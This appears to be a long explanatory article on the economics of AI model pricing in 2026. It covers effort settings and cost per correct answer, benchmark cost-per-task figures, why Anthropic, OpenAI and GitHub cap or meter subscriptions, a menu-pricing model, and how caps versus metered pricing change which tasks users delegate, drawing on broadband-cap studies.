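Whether it saves money to try low effort first and rerun failures at high effort depends on how often low effort succeeds. If a run costs L at low effort and H at high effort, and low effort solves a share p of tasks, this approach costs L + (1 − p) × H on average. That is less than H when p is greater than L ÷ H. With Sol's costs of $0.27 and $1.24, low effort saves money if it solves more than about 22 percent of tasks. The real threshold is somewhat different, because those costs come from tasks that Sol solved at every effort level, and failed runs tend to cost more.

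If the buyer also has to check every result under either approach, and each check costs V, trying low effort first saves money only if p is greater than (L + V) ÷ (H + V). A $1 check raises that threshold from 22 to 57 percent. When models are cheap and checks are expensive, it can make more sense to pay for high effort straight away.

Sun and colleagues used the tests' own graders, which are fast and reliable. A programmer with good automated tests has a similar way to check answers, but a lawyer who wants a contract summary does not. Without a check, a wrong answer produced at low effort looks finished, so nobody runs the task again.

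Waiting also has a cost. Sun and colleagues valued the time a model spends generating text at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. With that cost included, starting GPT-5.6 Terra at the low setting on Terminal-Bench saved 19.5 percent compared with always using extra high. Counting only the bill, it saved 4.8 percent. Waiting made up more than 80 percent of the total cost at every setting they compared for Terra. The 19.5 percent figure is closer to an upper limit because it assumes the user does nothing else while the agent runs, which is often untrue.

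### Leaving the setting alone

If a buyer doesn't choose an effort level, the model uses its default. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July these defaults differed between models, even from the same company. The GPT-5.6 models ran at medium. Anthropic's documentation gave high as the default for Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, but Fable 5 always reasons, while Opus 4.8 reasons only if the request turns reasoning on. Developers who leave the setting alone may therefore buy quite different amounts of computation depending on the model.

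Moon then tested whether explicitly setting effort to high, the default, makes a difference. Sonnet 5 answered the 30 problems of AIME 2026 five times each with effort set to high and five times each with the setting left out. According to the documentation, the two requests should do the same thing. Requests with the setting cost an average of 8.0 cents, and those without it cost 7.0 cents, with a 95 percent interval for the difference of 0.2 to 2.0 cents.

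I don't put much weight on that difference. The median costs were nearly the same, 4.17 and 4.09 cents, so a small number of expensive requests account for most of the gap. Moon also queued the explicit request before the default one in every pair, so a change in the service during the session could have produced the result. There were only 30 problems, all from one contest. Moon therefore describes the finding as a record of one session on 18 July rather than a general effect of the setting.

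More usefully for buyers, Moon counted wrong answers as well as costs. The cost per correct answer is the total spent, including on wrong answers, divided by the number of correct answers.

| Model and setting | Correct answers | Average cost per request | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, default | 28 of 30 | $0.023 | $0.025 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, default | 137 of 150 | $0.070 | $0.077 |
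| Claude Sonnet 5, explicit high | 139 of 150 | $0.080 | $0.087 |
| Claude Fable 5, default | 30 of 30 | $0.216 | $0.216 |

Terra was the cheapest by a wide margin, at about a ninth of Fable 5's cost per correct answer. Over the 30 problems, Fable 5 cost $5.78 more than Terra and got two more right, which is $2.89 for each additional correct answer. That is a lot for homework practice, but Fable 5 is the better buy if a wrong answer would cost the buyer $50 to put right. The $2.89 is a very rough figure because only two errors separated the models and each model had one request per problem.

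An average cost can also hide very different results from the same request. With Sonnet 5 explicitly set to high effort, attempts at one problem cost from less than a tenth of a cent to 39 cents. The only correct answer was expensive, so a buyer who saw only the bills might have mistaken the cheap, wrong attempts for efficient ones.

### Published cost-per-task figures

Buyers who can't run their own tests can look at published ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs each model through a fixed set of tests called the Intelligence Index. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) began publishing a cost per task, which is the total cost of running a model through the index divided by the number of tasks. The figures then ranged from $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to $3.25 for Fable 5, with GPT-5.5 at $0.99 and Claude Opus 4.8 at $1.78. Opus 4.8 scored 56 on the index against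 44 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and cost about 45 times as much per task.

Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November, three weeks after Gemini 4 Carbon, at a list price 25 percent lower. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Neon at extra high effort used about 15 percent more output tokens per task than Carbon at high. On output alone, 1.15 times the tokens at 0.75 times the price comes to 0.86 times the cost. The measured cost per task was $6.44 for Neon and $7.76 for Carbon, a saving of 17 percent, compared with the 25 percent difference in list price. Neon also scored one point higher.

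Effort affected cost more than the change of model did. At high effort, Neon matched Carbon's score for less than half of Carbon's cost, or under $3.88 per task. Going from high to extra high therefore cost at least $2.56 more per task and added one point to the overall score. On GDP.pdf, one of the knowledge-work tests in the index, Neon scored lower at extra high effort (28.0 percent) than at high (33.4 percent).

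The comparison uses Carbon's standard price, as does Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). With Google's half-price launch offer, Carbon would have cost about $3.88 per task, so Neon at extra high effort cost more until the end of November.

For coding agents, Artificial Analysis measured three models that scored almost the same. The table sets their cost per task beside their list prices.

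| Model and effort | Score | List price, input / output | List price relative to Neon | Cost per task | Cost relative to Neon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon, extra high | 59 | $3 / $15 | 1.0 | $6.86 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58 | $4 / $20 | 1.3 | $12.61 | 1.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, extra high | 58 | $8 / $40 | 2.7 | $15.47 | 2.3 |

The models rank in the same order by list price and by cost per task here, but the gaps between them differ. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token as Opus 5.5 but only 23 percent more per task. One reason is that re-read text, which agents use heavily, costs $0.20 per million tokens for both models. Another is that Opus ran at max effort and Fable one step below. Neon also ran in Google's own coding agent, Antigravity, while the two Claude models ran in Claude Code, so some of the difference may come from the software around the model.

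Costs per task can be compared only within the same version of the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced much of the index in late October, so the difference between $1.78 in June and $6.44 in November does not show that AI work became more expensive. The update added FrontierCode 2.0, which grades whether a project's maintainer would accept the agent's code, and a set of scientific research tasks that agents carry out in a terminal. It also dropped three older tests.

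Artificial Analysis's cost per task is also an average over all the tasks, whether or not the model solved them, so a model that gives up early and fails can look cheap. Two models with the same cost per task and different success rates have different costs per correct answer, which the index doesn't include. The ranking also depends on the mix of tests. A quarter of the November index is coding, a quarter is science, a quarter is knowledge work, and the rest is general knowledge and reasoning. A translation agency or a call centre does almost none of this, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the ranking could change on its work. They advise buyers to measure costs on a representative sample of their own requests. Buyers who also count the usable answers in that sample can calculate their cost per usable answer, which a price list doesn't show.

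## Why do sellers cap their subscriptions?

A subscriber pays the same fee however many tokens they use, but the seller's computing costs rise with every request. Without a limit, a few customers could cost the seller more than all the others pay. A usage cap limits how much any one customer can cost the seller.

### Light users, heavy users and agents

Suppose 100 people each pay $200 a month. Ninety of them cost the seller $50 each in computing, and ten cost $1,000 each. The seller collects $20,000 and spends $14,500. It loses $800 on each heavy user and covers those losses with the $150 it keeps from each light user. Economists call this a cross-subsidy. If ten of the light users become heavy ones, the computing bill rises to $24,000 and the plan loses money. The seller breaks even at about 16 heavy users.

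Heavy users of chat apps were fairly cheap to serve because they had to type each message and read each reply. At Claude Opus 4.8's list price, the input for a five-message chat costs about five cents, so someone who held 20 such chats every working day would use about $22 of input a month. An agent doesn't need that attention, so a user can start 20 coding jobs at once or leave them running overnight. Twenty 40-turn jobs a day would use about $766 of input a month at the same list price, even with caching.

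Subscribers also help pay for people who don't subscribe. In February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and about 50 million paying consumers, according to Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*. If each paying consumer paid $20 a month, the total would be $1 billion, or roughly $1.11 for every weekly user.

### The SemiAnalysis test

In June 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis bought every subscription that Anthropic and OpenAI offered and ran long coding tasks on each until it hit the weekly limit. The firm then calculated what the same tokens would have cost at API list prices. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* reports a monthly value of about $8,000 for Claude's $200 plan and about $14,000 for ChatGPT's. Before the test, people commonly put the maximum at around $2,000.

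Some subscribers get this kind of value from real work. *Analytic next-to-leading-order helicity cross sections for vector-boson production at finite transverse momentum* (2026), a particle physics paper, documents about two months of AI-assisted calculation on a subscription. At list price, the tokens would have cost about as much as renting computers for the paper's numerical checks, which was $6,000 to $20,000 by the paper's estimate. Two months on a $200-a-month plan cost $400.

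The seller's margin on a plan depends on how much of the allowance the subscriber uses:

margin = 1 − (serving cost at full use × utilisation) ÷ fee

SemiAnalysis assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI earn a 75 percent margin on their list prices, so a dollar of API usage costs them 25 cents to serve. Full use of the $200 Claude plan would then cost Anthropic $2,000, and full use of the $200 ChatGPT plan would cost OpenAI $3,500. At 5 percent utilisation, the Claude plan would cost $100 to serve and have a 50 percent margin. The Claude plan would break even at 10 percent utilisation ($200 ÷ $2,000) and the ChatGPT plan at 5.7 percent ($200 ÷ $3,500).

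These percentages move a lot with the assumed margin.

| Assumed margin on list price | Claude $200 plan breaks even at | ChatGPT $200 plan breaks even at | Usage at list price that the fee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 2.9% | $400 |
| 75% | 10% | 5.7% | $800 |
| 90% | 25% | 14.3% | $2,000 |

If the two companies have the same serving costs, each breaks even on a subscriber who does $800 of work a month. That is a smaller percentage of OpenAI's allowance because its allowance is larger. The larger allowance also means OpenAI can lose up to $3,300 a month on one customer, compared with $1,800 for Anthropic.

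Willison, a programmer and heavy user of coding agents, estimated that his use would cost about $1,000 a month each for Claude and ChatGPT at API prices. That would be an eighth of the allowance on a $200 Claude plan and a fourteenth on a $200 ChatGPT plan, so he would be far from either cap. But if the seller's margin on list price were 75 percent, serving him would cost $250 a month, and the seller would already be losing $50.

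The cheaper plans allow less usage per dollar, so the sellers in effect offer a volume discount through the size of the cap. SemiAnalysis put break-even at 20 percent utilisation on the two lower Claude plans and 11.4 percent on the two lower ChatGPT plans. At the same 75 percent margin, a subscriber who fully used one of these plans would get usage worth 20 times the fee at API prices on Claude or 35 times on ChatGPT, compared with 40 or 70 times on the $200 plans. A $20 Claude subscriber could therefore get at most about $400 of usage.

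### What the tokens cost the seller

Anthropic and OpenAI don't list their serving costs alongside their prices, so the 75 percent needs checking against other evidence. One problem is that the cost of a token depends on how fast it is served. A provider can process many requests together, which makes each token cheaper but each reply slower. Ege Erdil's *Inference Economics of Language Models* (2025) models this trade-off, and Anthropic's batch discount and fast-mode surcharge follow the same pattern. If Anthropic covers its costs at the half-price batch rate, its margin on the same tokens at list price would be at least 50 percent, though batch work is probably cheaper to serve because it can fill idle machines.

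DeepSeek's margin can also be estimated from the prices of rival hosts of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If the cheapest host covers its costs at $0.42 per million output tokens and DeepSeek's costs are similar, DeepSeek's price of $1.20 includes a margin of at least 65 percent. The margin could be smaller, because the cheapest host may be running a compressed version of the model or losing money to attract customers.

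Anthropic's stock market filing gives firmer limits. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an analyst's summary, puts revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion and spending on computing and infrastructure at $18.8 billion. That spending was 57 percent of revenue and covers more than serving customers, so the average margin over serving costs was at least 43 percent. The figure mixes subscriptions with API sales, but it makes SemiAnalysis's 75 percent believable, though the margin could also be 50 percent.

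The filing also puts an upper limit on what subscribers cost Anthropic. Subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion, 21 percent of revenue. Even if Anthropic had spent its whole computing budget on subscribers, they would have cost 2.7 times what they paid. Under SemiAnalysis's assumption, a subscriber who uses up the $200 plan costs ten times the fee, so the average subscriber must be far below the cap. If the other customers, who pay by usage, cost 25 cents per dollar of revenue, they account for $6.6 billion of computing. That leaves $12.2 billion, or 1.8 times subscription revenue, for subscribers, free users, research and training new models. The filing doesn't divide the $12.2 billion, so it doesn't show whether subscriptions as a whole make money.

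Dividing $14,000 by $200 doesn't measure a subsidy. Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'* points out that API-equivalent value is a retail price, well above what the companies spend, and that most subscribers stay far below their usage caps. OpenAI has not lost $14,000 in sales, since few people on a $200 plan would buy that much at list price.

API-equivalent value also changes when list prices change. In September, Anthropic cut the price of re-reading text on Fable 5.1, which roughly halved the API-equivalent value of the input for a typical agent job, even though the work and the computing it required stayed the same.

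### Tighter caps and more metering

Anthropic first limited Claude subscribers' usage over five-hour periods, then added weekly limits in August 2025. A five-hour limit spreads out demand, but it resets about 33 times a week. Someone working office hours can use perhaps eight of those periods, while an agent that runs day and night can use them all. A weekly limit restricts round-the-clock use and has little effect on people working office hours. In spring 2026 Anthropic also tightened limits at peak hours, when extra requests need extra machines. DeepSeek addresses the same problem with an off-peak discount.

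Limits have also gone up. On 13 May 2026 Anthropic temporarily raised weekly limits in Claude Code by 50 percent. It extended the offer to 19 August (*Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026), and the higher limits were still in place on 29 August. That day Anthropic announced that the increase would become a permanent 25 percent from 14 September, according to the text quoted by Reece (2026), a software developer. Going from 150 to 125 percent of the old limit is a 17 percent cut, as Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement, but it still left subscribers with a higher limit than in early May.

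SemiAnalysis published its results on 10 June, while the 50 percent increase was in force. If it ran Claude in Claude Code under the higher limit, the $8,000 would have fallen to about $6,700 from mid-September, and break-even utilisation would have risen from 10 to 12 percent. The $800 of usage that brings a subscriber to break-even would be unchanged.

When GitHub announced that Copilot would move from counted requests to credits in June 2026, it said it had "absorbed much of the escalating inference cost" of long agent sessions and could no longer do so. Just before the announcement, it had stopped self-service sign-ups for businesses to protect reliability. It also stopped letting users continue on a cheaper model after they ran out of requests. To soften the change, it gave companies on the $19 plan $30 of monthly credits for the first three months, and companies on the $39 plan $70.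 Annual subscribers kept the request system until their plans expired, but each request to some models counted for more.

GitHub had good reason to move early. Copilot resells models from other developers, so GitHub has to buy many of its tokens, and a dollar of usage probably costs a reseller closer to a dollar than to 25 cents. GitHub sells the credits at list price, so even a subscriber who uses all of them can't cost it much.

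Anthropic moved large customers the same way. By July 2026 it was labeling Enterprise plans that include usage in the seat price "legacy" on its help pages. It now charges $20 a seat each month for its self-service Enterprise plan and bills all usage at API rates, according to Sacra. The seller needs no cap on such a plan, because heavy users bring in the most profit. The buyer takes on the risk of heavy use and has to set its own limits. Tom's Hardware mentions an unnamed company that spent $500 million in a month because it had set no limits.

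Anthropic started metering its most expensive model for individuals. It first planned to include Claude Fable 5 in paid plans only until 22 June, Tom's Guide reported, and eventually ended the offer on 19 July. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* lists the terms that still applied in early December. Subscribers on the $20 Pro plan and standard Team seats pay for Fable with usage credits. Those on the $100 and $200 plans and premium seats can spend up to half their weekly limit on Fable, which uses up that limit faster than other Claude models. The same terms apply to Fable 5.2, apart from some temporary extra usage after its November launch.

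The costs of serving the $20 plan probably explain the split. With a 75 percent margin on list price, $20 covers the cost of serving $80 of usage at list prices. At Fable 5's July prices, the input for one 40-turn job cost $3.49, so 23 jobs a month, about one each working day, would have used up the fee before counting any output.

On 30 October Anthropic renamed its more expensive plans Max, at $100, and Ultra, at $200. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026), weekly limits stayed the same, but verified Ultra accounts no longer had a five-hour limit, though newer accounts could still face one. The verification requirement suggests that the five-hour limit had also helped to stop people sharing or reselling accounts, but Anthropic may have dropped it simply because it had more capacity to spare.

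OpenAI changed its terms in November and December. According to Gupta (2026), in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*, OpenAI emailed Codex users to say it had been undercounting the usage from some GPT-6.2 requests. After the correction, users reached their limits sooner for the same fee, but OpenAI didn't say in the email how much sooner. From December, ChatGPT and Codex share one allowance on the Plus, Pro and Business plans. OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits* explains that the allowance is measured in tokens and excludes quick "Instant" chats, and that subscribers who run out can wait, upgrade or buy credits. The earlier system counted messages, and OpenAI hadn't disclosed the size of the new limits, according to Keverenge (2026) in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*.

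A shared allowance is easier to use up than two separate ones. Someone with 100 units for each product who needs 150 for coding and 20 for chat can use only 120 under separate limits, but all 170 under a shared limit of 200. OpenAI therefore has to accept higher costs or set the shared limit below the sum of the old ones. It expects most users to wait for a reset no more often than before.

Competition has kept subscription fees almost unchanged. Claude's plans cost $20, $100 and $200 in November 2026, and the $20 and $200 prices were the same in March. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can easily raise its fees or cut features, according to Tom's Hardware, and Tom's Guide describes the generous limits as a way to win customers and form habits while the market is still open. When the fee is fixed, a smaller allowance raises the price of each unit of work. Customers find that harder to notice than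 a higher fee because plans measure usage in different units. Sacra reports that many companies use both sellers' models and move work between them as new versions come out. Either seller therefore risks losing business if it tightens its limits alone.

### A model of the best menu

*Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025, revised March 2026) works out what a profit-seeking seller should offer if customers differ in what they use AI for. An earlier paper, *The Economics of Large Language Models* (February 2025), set out much of the same mathematics but reached a different result on the best contract.

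A customer may have hundreds of kinds of task and value each differently, and the seller can't see those values or how the customer divides tokens among the tasks. Bergemann and colleagues show that a single number still describes each customer if tokens improve results with diminishing returns, at the same rate for every task. For example, quality might grow with the square root of the tokens spent, so that four times the tokens doubles the quality.

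Suppose Anna has one task and values each unit of quality at $5, while Ben has two tasks that he values at $3 and $4 per unit. With 100 tokens, Anna gets 5 × 10 = $50 of value. Ben does best by putting 36 tokens into the first task and 64 into the second, which gives him 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = $50. They also get equal value from any other budget, because Ben's index, √(3² + 4²) = 5, is the same as Anna's. The seller doesn't need to know anything else about either of them.

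The general formula, from Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, is:

index = (sum over tasks of value^(1/(1 − k)))^(1 − k)

Here k measures how fast quality grows with tokens, and the square-root case has k = ½.

The seller now has to sort customers by their index without being able to see it. Suppose half are light users with an index of 4, half are heavy users with an index of 6, and each unit of tokens costs the seller $1. If the seller could see each customer's index, it would offer light users 4 units for $8 and heavy users 9 units for $18, which is what those budgets are worth to them. But a heavy user would get $12 of value from the small budget and pay only $8. To stop heavy users from switching, the seller would have to cut the price of the large budget to $14. It would then make $4 on each light user and $5 on each heavy one.

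The seller can earn more by shrinking the small budget. If it contains 1 unit and sells for $4, a heavy user gains only $2 by switching to it, so the seller can charge $16 for the large budget. Profit is now $3 on a light user and $7 on a heavy one. Heavy users pay four times as much in total but $1.78 per unit instead of $4. Light users get a quarter of the tokens that would be worth buying at cost, because heavy users would switch to the small budget if it were larger.

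In the revised paper, buyers pay a fee for a budget and spend it on input, output and other kinds of token at the seller's marginal cost, the cost of producing one more token. If the seller marked up output tokens more than input tokens, buyers would use too few output tokens, get less value from the same amount of computing, and pay less for the plan. The seller therefore earns more by keeping token prices in proportion to marginal cost and taking its profit from the fee. The February 2025 paper instead proposed two-part tariffs, a fixed fee plus a price per token, with higher markups for heavier users.

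Cheap open models change who buys and how much. According to *How should AI be priced?* (2026), a Toulouse School of Economics article on the study, low-value users switch to the open model and high-value users stay with the better one. Users in the middle might leave or split their work between the two, so the proprietary seller should lower its prices for them. Lindy, a start-up that sells AI assistants, split its work this way, moving much of it to DeepSeek V4 and keeping Anthropic's models for harder jobs such as coding. Tom's Hardware reports that this saved Lindy millions of dollars.

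### How far real plans fit the model

Claude's plans come close to the model's menu, since subscribers buy a budget, choose how to spend it, and use it up faster on the more expensive models. Google Cloud's discounts for committed spending also fit, because one version of the best contract gives cheaper tokens to buyers who promise a minimum spend. The Toulouse article described all paid Claude users as having access to the same family of models, which was accurate when it appeared in March. Since July, the $20 plan has excluded Fable from its allowance, which is closer to ChatGPT's practice of reserving some models for its most expensive plan.

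GitHub's credits fit this explanation less well. API rates include the model developer's margin, so any profit comes from the token prices and not from the fee.

The biggest difference between the model and real subscriptions is that the seller in the model never sells a budget for less than it costs to serve. Heavy users in the example pay $16 for tokens that cost $9. If SemiAnalysis is right, the $200 Claude plan includes tokens that cost $2,000. Anthropic can offer that only because most people won't use it all, or because it is willing to lose money for growth. Customers in the model know their needs and buy a budget to match, while real subscribers often buy far more than they use, and their fees cover the cost of heavy users.

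The model also has no time periods, so it doesn't explain five-hour and weekly limits, which exist partly because unused computing capacity can't be saved for later. Its assumption about returns is doubtful too, since Wani and colleagues found that extra reasoning helps far more on some tasks than on others. Customers with different tasks may value the same budget differently, even if a single index would rank them as equal.

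Developers pay a constant price per token with no fee, and the Toulouse article interprets this as a sign that sellers are putting growth ahead of profit. In the model, constant prices at marginal cost create the most total value and leave the seller no profit. Anthropic's accounts don't fit that reading well, since its revenue was well above its total spending on computing. A constant price can still include a large margin. If API prices were close to cost, the $200 plans would break even at only 2.5 percent utilisation for Claude and 1.4 percent for ChatGPT.

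### Cheaper tokens and bigger bills

The price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly. According to the Toulouse article, the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell by about 90 percent in its first 16 months on the market, or about 82 percent a year. Averages across whole product ranges don't hold ability fixed. *LLM Pricing* (Dilmegani, 2026) tracks launch prices for more than 160 models by size class, counting three input tokens for each output token and ignoring cache discounts. These assumptions suit chats better than agents, which mostly re-read cached text.

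Buyers who want the best model don't get the full benefit of falling token prices. Those who moved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 in June 2026 paid twice as much per token. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) lists September prices per million output tokens of $0.50 for GLM 5.3 Flash, a cheap model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $25 for Claude Opus 5.

Computing per task has also grown faster than token prices have fallen. Bai and colleagues found that coding agents use 1,200 times as many tokens as chats. At that ratio, if the price per token fell by 90 percent, a developer who switched from chat to an agent would still pay 120 times as much per problem as before. Even if the provider then took another 90 percent off every token for caching, the bill would be 12 times the original.

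Anthropic's revenue shows the same effect across many customers. Sacra reports that the company estimated price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, but revenue still rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion. Adding the $600 million back suggests that sales at the old prices would have grown by about 52 percent.

When serving costs fall, sellers can loosen caps as well as cut prices. SemiAnalysis expects that a $20 plan offering models at the level of Opus 4.8 could soon be profitable to serve. It also expects the newest models to remain expensive to run, so sellers may offer the most advanced features only through the API.

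## How do caps and metered prices change what people hand to AI?

A developer who pays by the token spends a little more with every request, while a subscriber pays nothing extra until they reach the cap. Two people with the same model and the same to-do list can therefore sensibly give the model different tasks.

### A week with 100 units

Suppose a consultant has five tasks she could give an AI agent this week. The table shows what each is worth to her, after allowing for the time she would spend checking the result, and how many units of computing it uses. She either has a subscription with a cap of 100 units a week or pays $1 per unit on a meter.

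| Task | Value | Units | Value per unit | Under the cap | On the meter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a spreadsheet | $50 | 5 | $10.00 | Yes | Yes |
| Research a report | $200 | 50 | $4.00 | Yes | Yes |
| Analyse survey data | $100 | 40 | $2.50 | Yes | Yes |
| Draft slides | $60 | 30 | $2.00 | No | Yes |
| Reword an email | $1 | 2 | $0.50 | Yes | No |

Under metered pricing, she delegates a task if it is worth more than its tokens cost. That is true of the first four tasks, which use 125 units. They cost her $125 and are worth $410, so she gains $285. She doesn't delegate the email, because it would cost $2 and is worth $1.

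Under the cap, she does best by doing the first three tasks, which use 95 units. The slides need 30 and she has five left, so she drops them. The email fits and costs her nothing, because the leftover units have no better use. Her total is $351, less the subscription fee. The subscription is the better deal if the fee is below $66 a week, even though it leads her to skip a $60 task and do a $1 one.

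The real cost of using capped units is their shadow price, the value of the best task she gives up by spending them. After the email she has three units left, so a task that needs three or fewer would be free. To fit in a task that needs 10, the cheapest option is to replace the survey analysis with the slides, which loses $40. Those 10 units therefore cost her $4 each, four times the metered price, although the app charges her nothing for them.

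She has to work this out herself, because a usage display usually shows only how much of the allowance she has used. If she started on Monday by rewording 20 emails, she would get $20 of value from 40 units. The spreadsheet and the report would still fit in the remaining 60, but the $100 survey analysis would not.

### Resets, leftovers and smaller models

Unused allowance normally disappears at the reset, so the shadow price of a unit falls towards zero as the reset approaches. Someone with 30 spare units on the last evening loses nothing by running a long job that will probably fail, but someone with a full week of work ahead should be much more careful on the first morning.

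Because the allowance resets, a task that doesn't fit under the cap may only be delayed. If waiting a week reduces the value of the slides from $60 to $50, the cap costs the consultant $10, as long as next week's allowance has room for them. She could also start the slides with her five spare units and finish them after the reset. With an AI agent, the pause is usually long enough for the cache to expire, so she would use extra allowance to process the history again.

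Using a smaller model can also stretch the allowance. If one can handle the survey analysis with a sixth as many units, the analysis takes about seven units instead of 40, and all five tasks fit. On the meter, the switch would save her about $33. Under the cap, it would save her nothing in a quiet week, so she would have no reason to accept even a slightly worse answer. People who switch only when they are close to the limit may do it too late, after the large model has used most of the allowance on work the small one could have done.

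Usage credits combine the two schemes. If the consultant can buy extra units at $1 each, she pays $25 for the 25 units she is short and drafts the slides. She should then also skip the email, because it would add $2 to her bill. When she doesn't yet know how busy the week will be, the expected cost of a unit is:

shadow price = price of an extra unit × probability of running out before the reset

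If she has a 40 percent chance of running out, the two-unit email costs her 80 cents on average and is worth doing. At 60 percent, the average cost rises to $1.20 and the email isn't worth doing.

### How people behaved under broadband caps

Home internet plans used to pose the same problem. Nevo, Turner and Williams (2016), in *Usage-Based Pricing and Demand for Residential Broadband*, studied subscribers on a three-part tariff, with a fixed fee, an allowance and a price for each unit of data above it. Their data recorded usage at short intervals, so they could follow each household's shadow price through the month. Households responded to this price, so their behaviour depended on how likely they were to exceed the allowance as well as on what they had already been charged.

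Nevo and colleagues then used these responses to estimate how much people would pay for different plans, and simulated other ways of charging. In the simulations, usage-based pricing eliminated low-value traffic, the equivalent of the consultant's $1 email. Because this result comes from a fitted model of demand, it depends more on assumptions than the result of a trial that moved some households to metered pricing would.

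People don't choose between plans purely on cost. In *Paying too much and being happy about it*, Lambrecht and Skiera (2006) found that many customers prefer a flat rate even when paying for what they use would be cheaper, which economists call flat-rate bias. Some customers made the opposite mistake, paying per use when a flat rate would have been cheaper, but this was less common and less persistent.

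Skiera and Lambrecht's slides *Flat-Rate versus Pay-per-Use Pricing* (2005) show how large the bias can be. They cover three months of bills for 10,882 customers of an internet provider with three tariffs. On the middle tariff, 48 percent of customers would have paid less on the smallest one, and on the unlimited tariff, 28 percent would have paid less on one of the other two. Only 6 percent of customers on the smallest tariff would have paid less on a bigger one. Customers whose tariff was too large paid on average more than twice what they needed to.

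A survey of 941 customers helped explain why. Some wanted insurance against a high bill, and others enjoyed using the internet more when no meter was running, which the researchers call the taxi meter effect. Many also overestimated how much they would use in their busiest month. The effort of comparing tariffs made no measurable difference.

Flat-rate bias also benefited the seller. Customers who overpaid for a flat rate were not significantly more likely to leave, while those who had picked too small a tariff left much more often. A company that sells AI subscriptions can therefore expect to keep many of its light users, whose fees subsidize the heavy users.

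### What may not carry over to agents

For a heavy user of AI, the flat rate is usually cheaper, so choosing it doesn't reflect a bias. SemiAnalysis estimated that a subscriber to the $200 Claude plan came out ahead after using 2.5 percent of the allowance. Light users are more like the broadband customers. Someone on a $20 plan who sends 30 requests a month like the example in the first section pays roughly three times the metered price, though the fee also covers the app.

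Household internet use had a natural limit because people can only watch so many films. An agent can keep working while its owner sleeps, so a flat rate could encourage far more low-value use than it did with broadband. Checking the results takes human time, which limits such use among careful users but does little to stop people who let agents run and ignore most of the output.

Agents are also harder to budget for. A film uses a fairly predictable amount of data, but the cost of a coding task varies a lot from run to run. This variation probably strengthens the insurance motive. It also makes the shadow price harder to judge, especially when the seller doesn't publish the size of the allowance or changes how it counts usage.

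The biggest difference may be that the broadband customers were spending their own money, whereas many people who use AI at work never see a bill.

### Does cheaper AI lead to more use?

Economists measure the response to price with an elasticity, the percentage change in use that goes with a 1 percent change in price. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) used records of more than 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers pay by the token for hundreds of models. For the 13 months to November 2025, it compared each model's total use with the average price customers paid for it, after cache discounts. A 10 percent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, an elasticity of about −0.05 to −0.07.

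If customers responded to a price cut that way, halving a model's price would raise its use by about 4 percent and cut the seller's revenue from it by 48 percent. But the comparison is between different models, and better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular. Customers paid $1.96 per million tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $0.15 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Sonnet cost 13 times as much and was still used about 1.5 times as much, presumably because customers found it better. Such differences in quality can hide a strong response to price.

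An earlier study of the same marketplace, *Demand for LLMs* (2025), found a similar pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the most expensive models, received the most input tokens, while Gemini 2.0 Flash generated the most output. Many other models, including some cheap ones, had almost no users.

Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, say they did not test for causes. OpenRouter's customers all pay on a meter and can easily change models, so the figures can't show what subscribers do under a cap. Averages over whole categories of work also hide differences. Programming had the highest volume at about the median price of $0.73 per million tokens, while users paid far more for technology questions and still asked a lot of them.

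Figures over time suggest the opposite. *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a brief from the consultancy Bain that found token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while consumption grew by 450 percent. Companies were therefore spending about 2.75 times as much, for 5.5 times as many tokens. Rogelberg relates this to the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

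Cheaper tokens alone raise total spending only if halving the price more than doubles use. Price almost certainly doesn't explain all of Bain's growth, because over the same year the models improved, companies adopted agents, and some employers pushed their staff to use more AI. If it did, the elasticity would be about 2.5, more than 40 times the OpenRouter estimate.

The average price buyers pay also depends on which models they choose. *After Amazon, Meta Also Limits AI Use* (Bu, 2026), a Chinese-language article, describes an index from the data company Silicon Data that tracks the average amount paid per million tokens. The index more than doubled between December 2025 and May 2026, then fell on seven consecutive trading days in June. Rogelberg instead describes the same index as showing that spending doubled. If Bu's description is right, buyers were moving to more expensive models,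 or using more of the expensive kinds of token, while the price of a given level of ability was still falling. The investment firm Citadel interpreted the June drop as a move to cheaper models, but a week and a half is too short to establish a trend.

There is little causal evidence on how caps and metered prices affect AI use. A convincing estimate needs a price to change while the model and the demand for it stay the same. Several recent changes come close to meeting these conditions.

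- **GitHub's move to credits.** Only monthly Copilot subscribers switched in June 2026. Comparing them with annual subscribers would be informative, though people who buy annual plans may be different to begin with.
- **Anthropic's weekly limits.** The September cut should have changed the behaviour of subscribers who had been close to the old limit, but not of those far below it.
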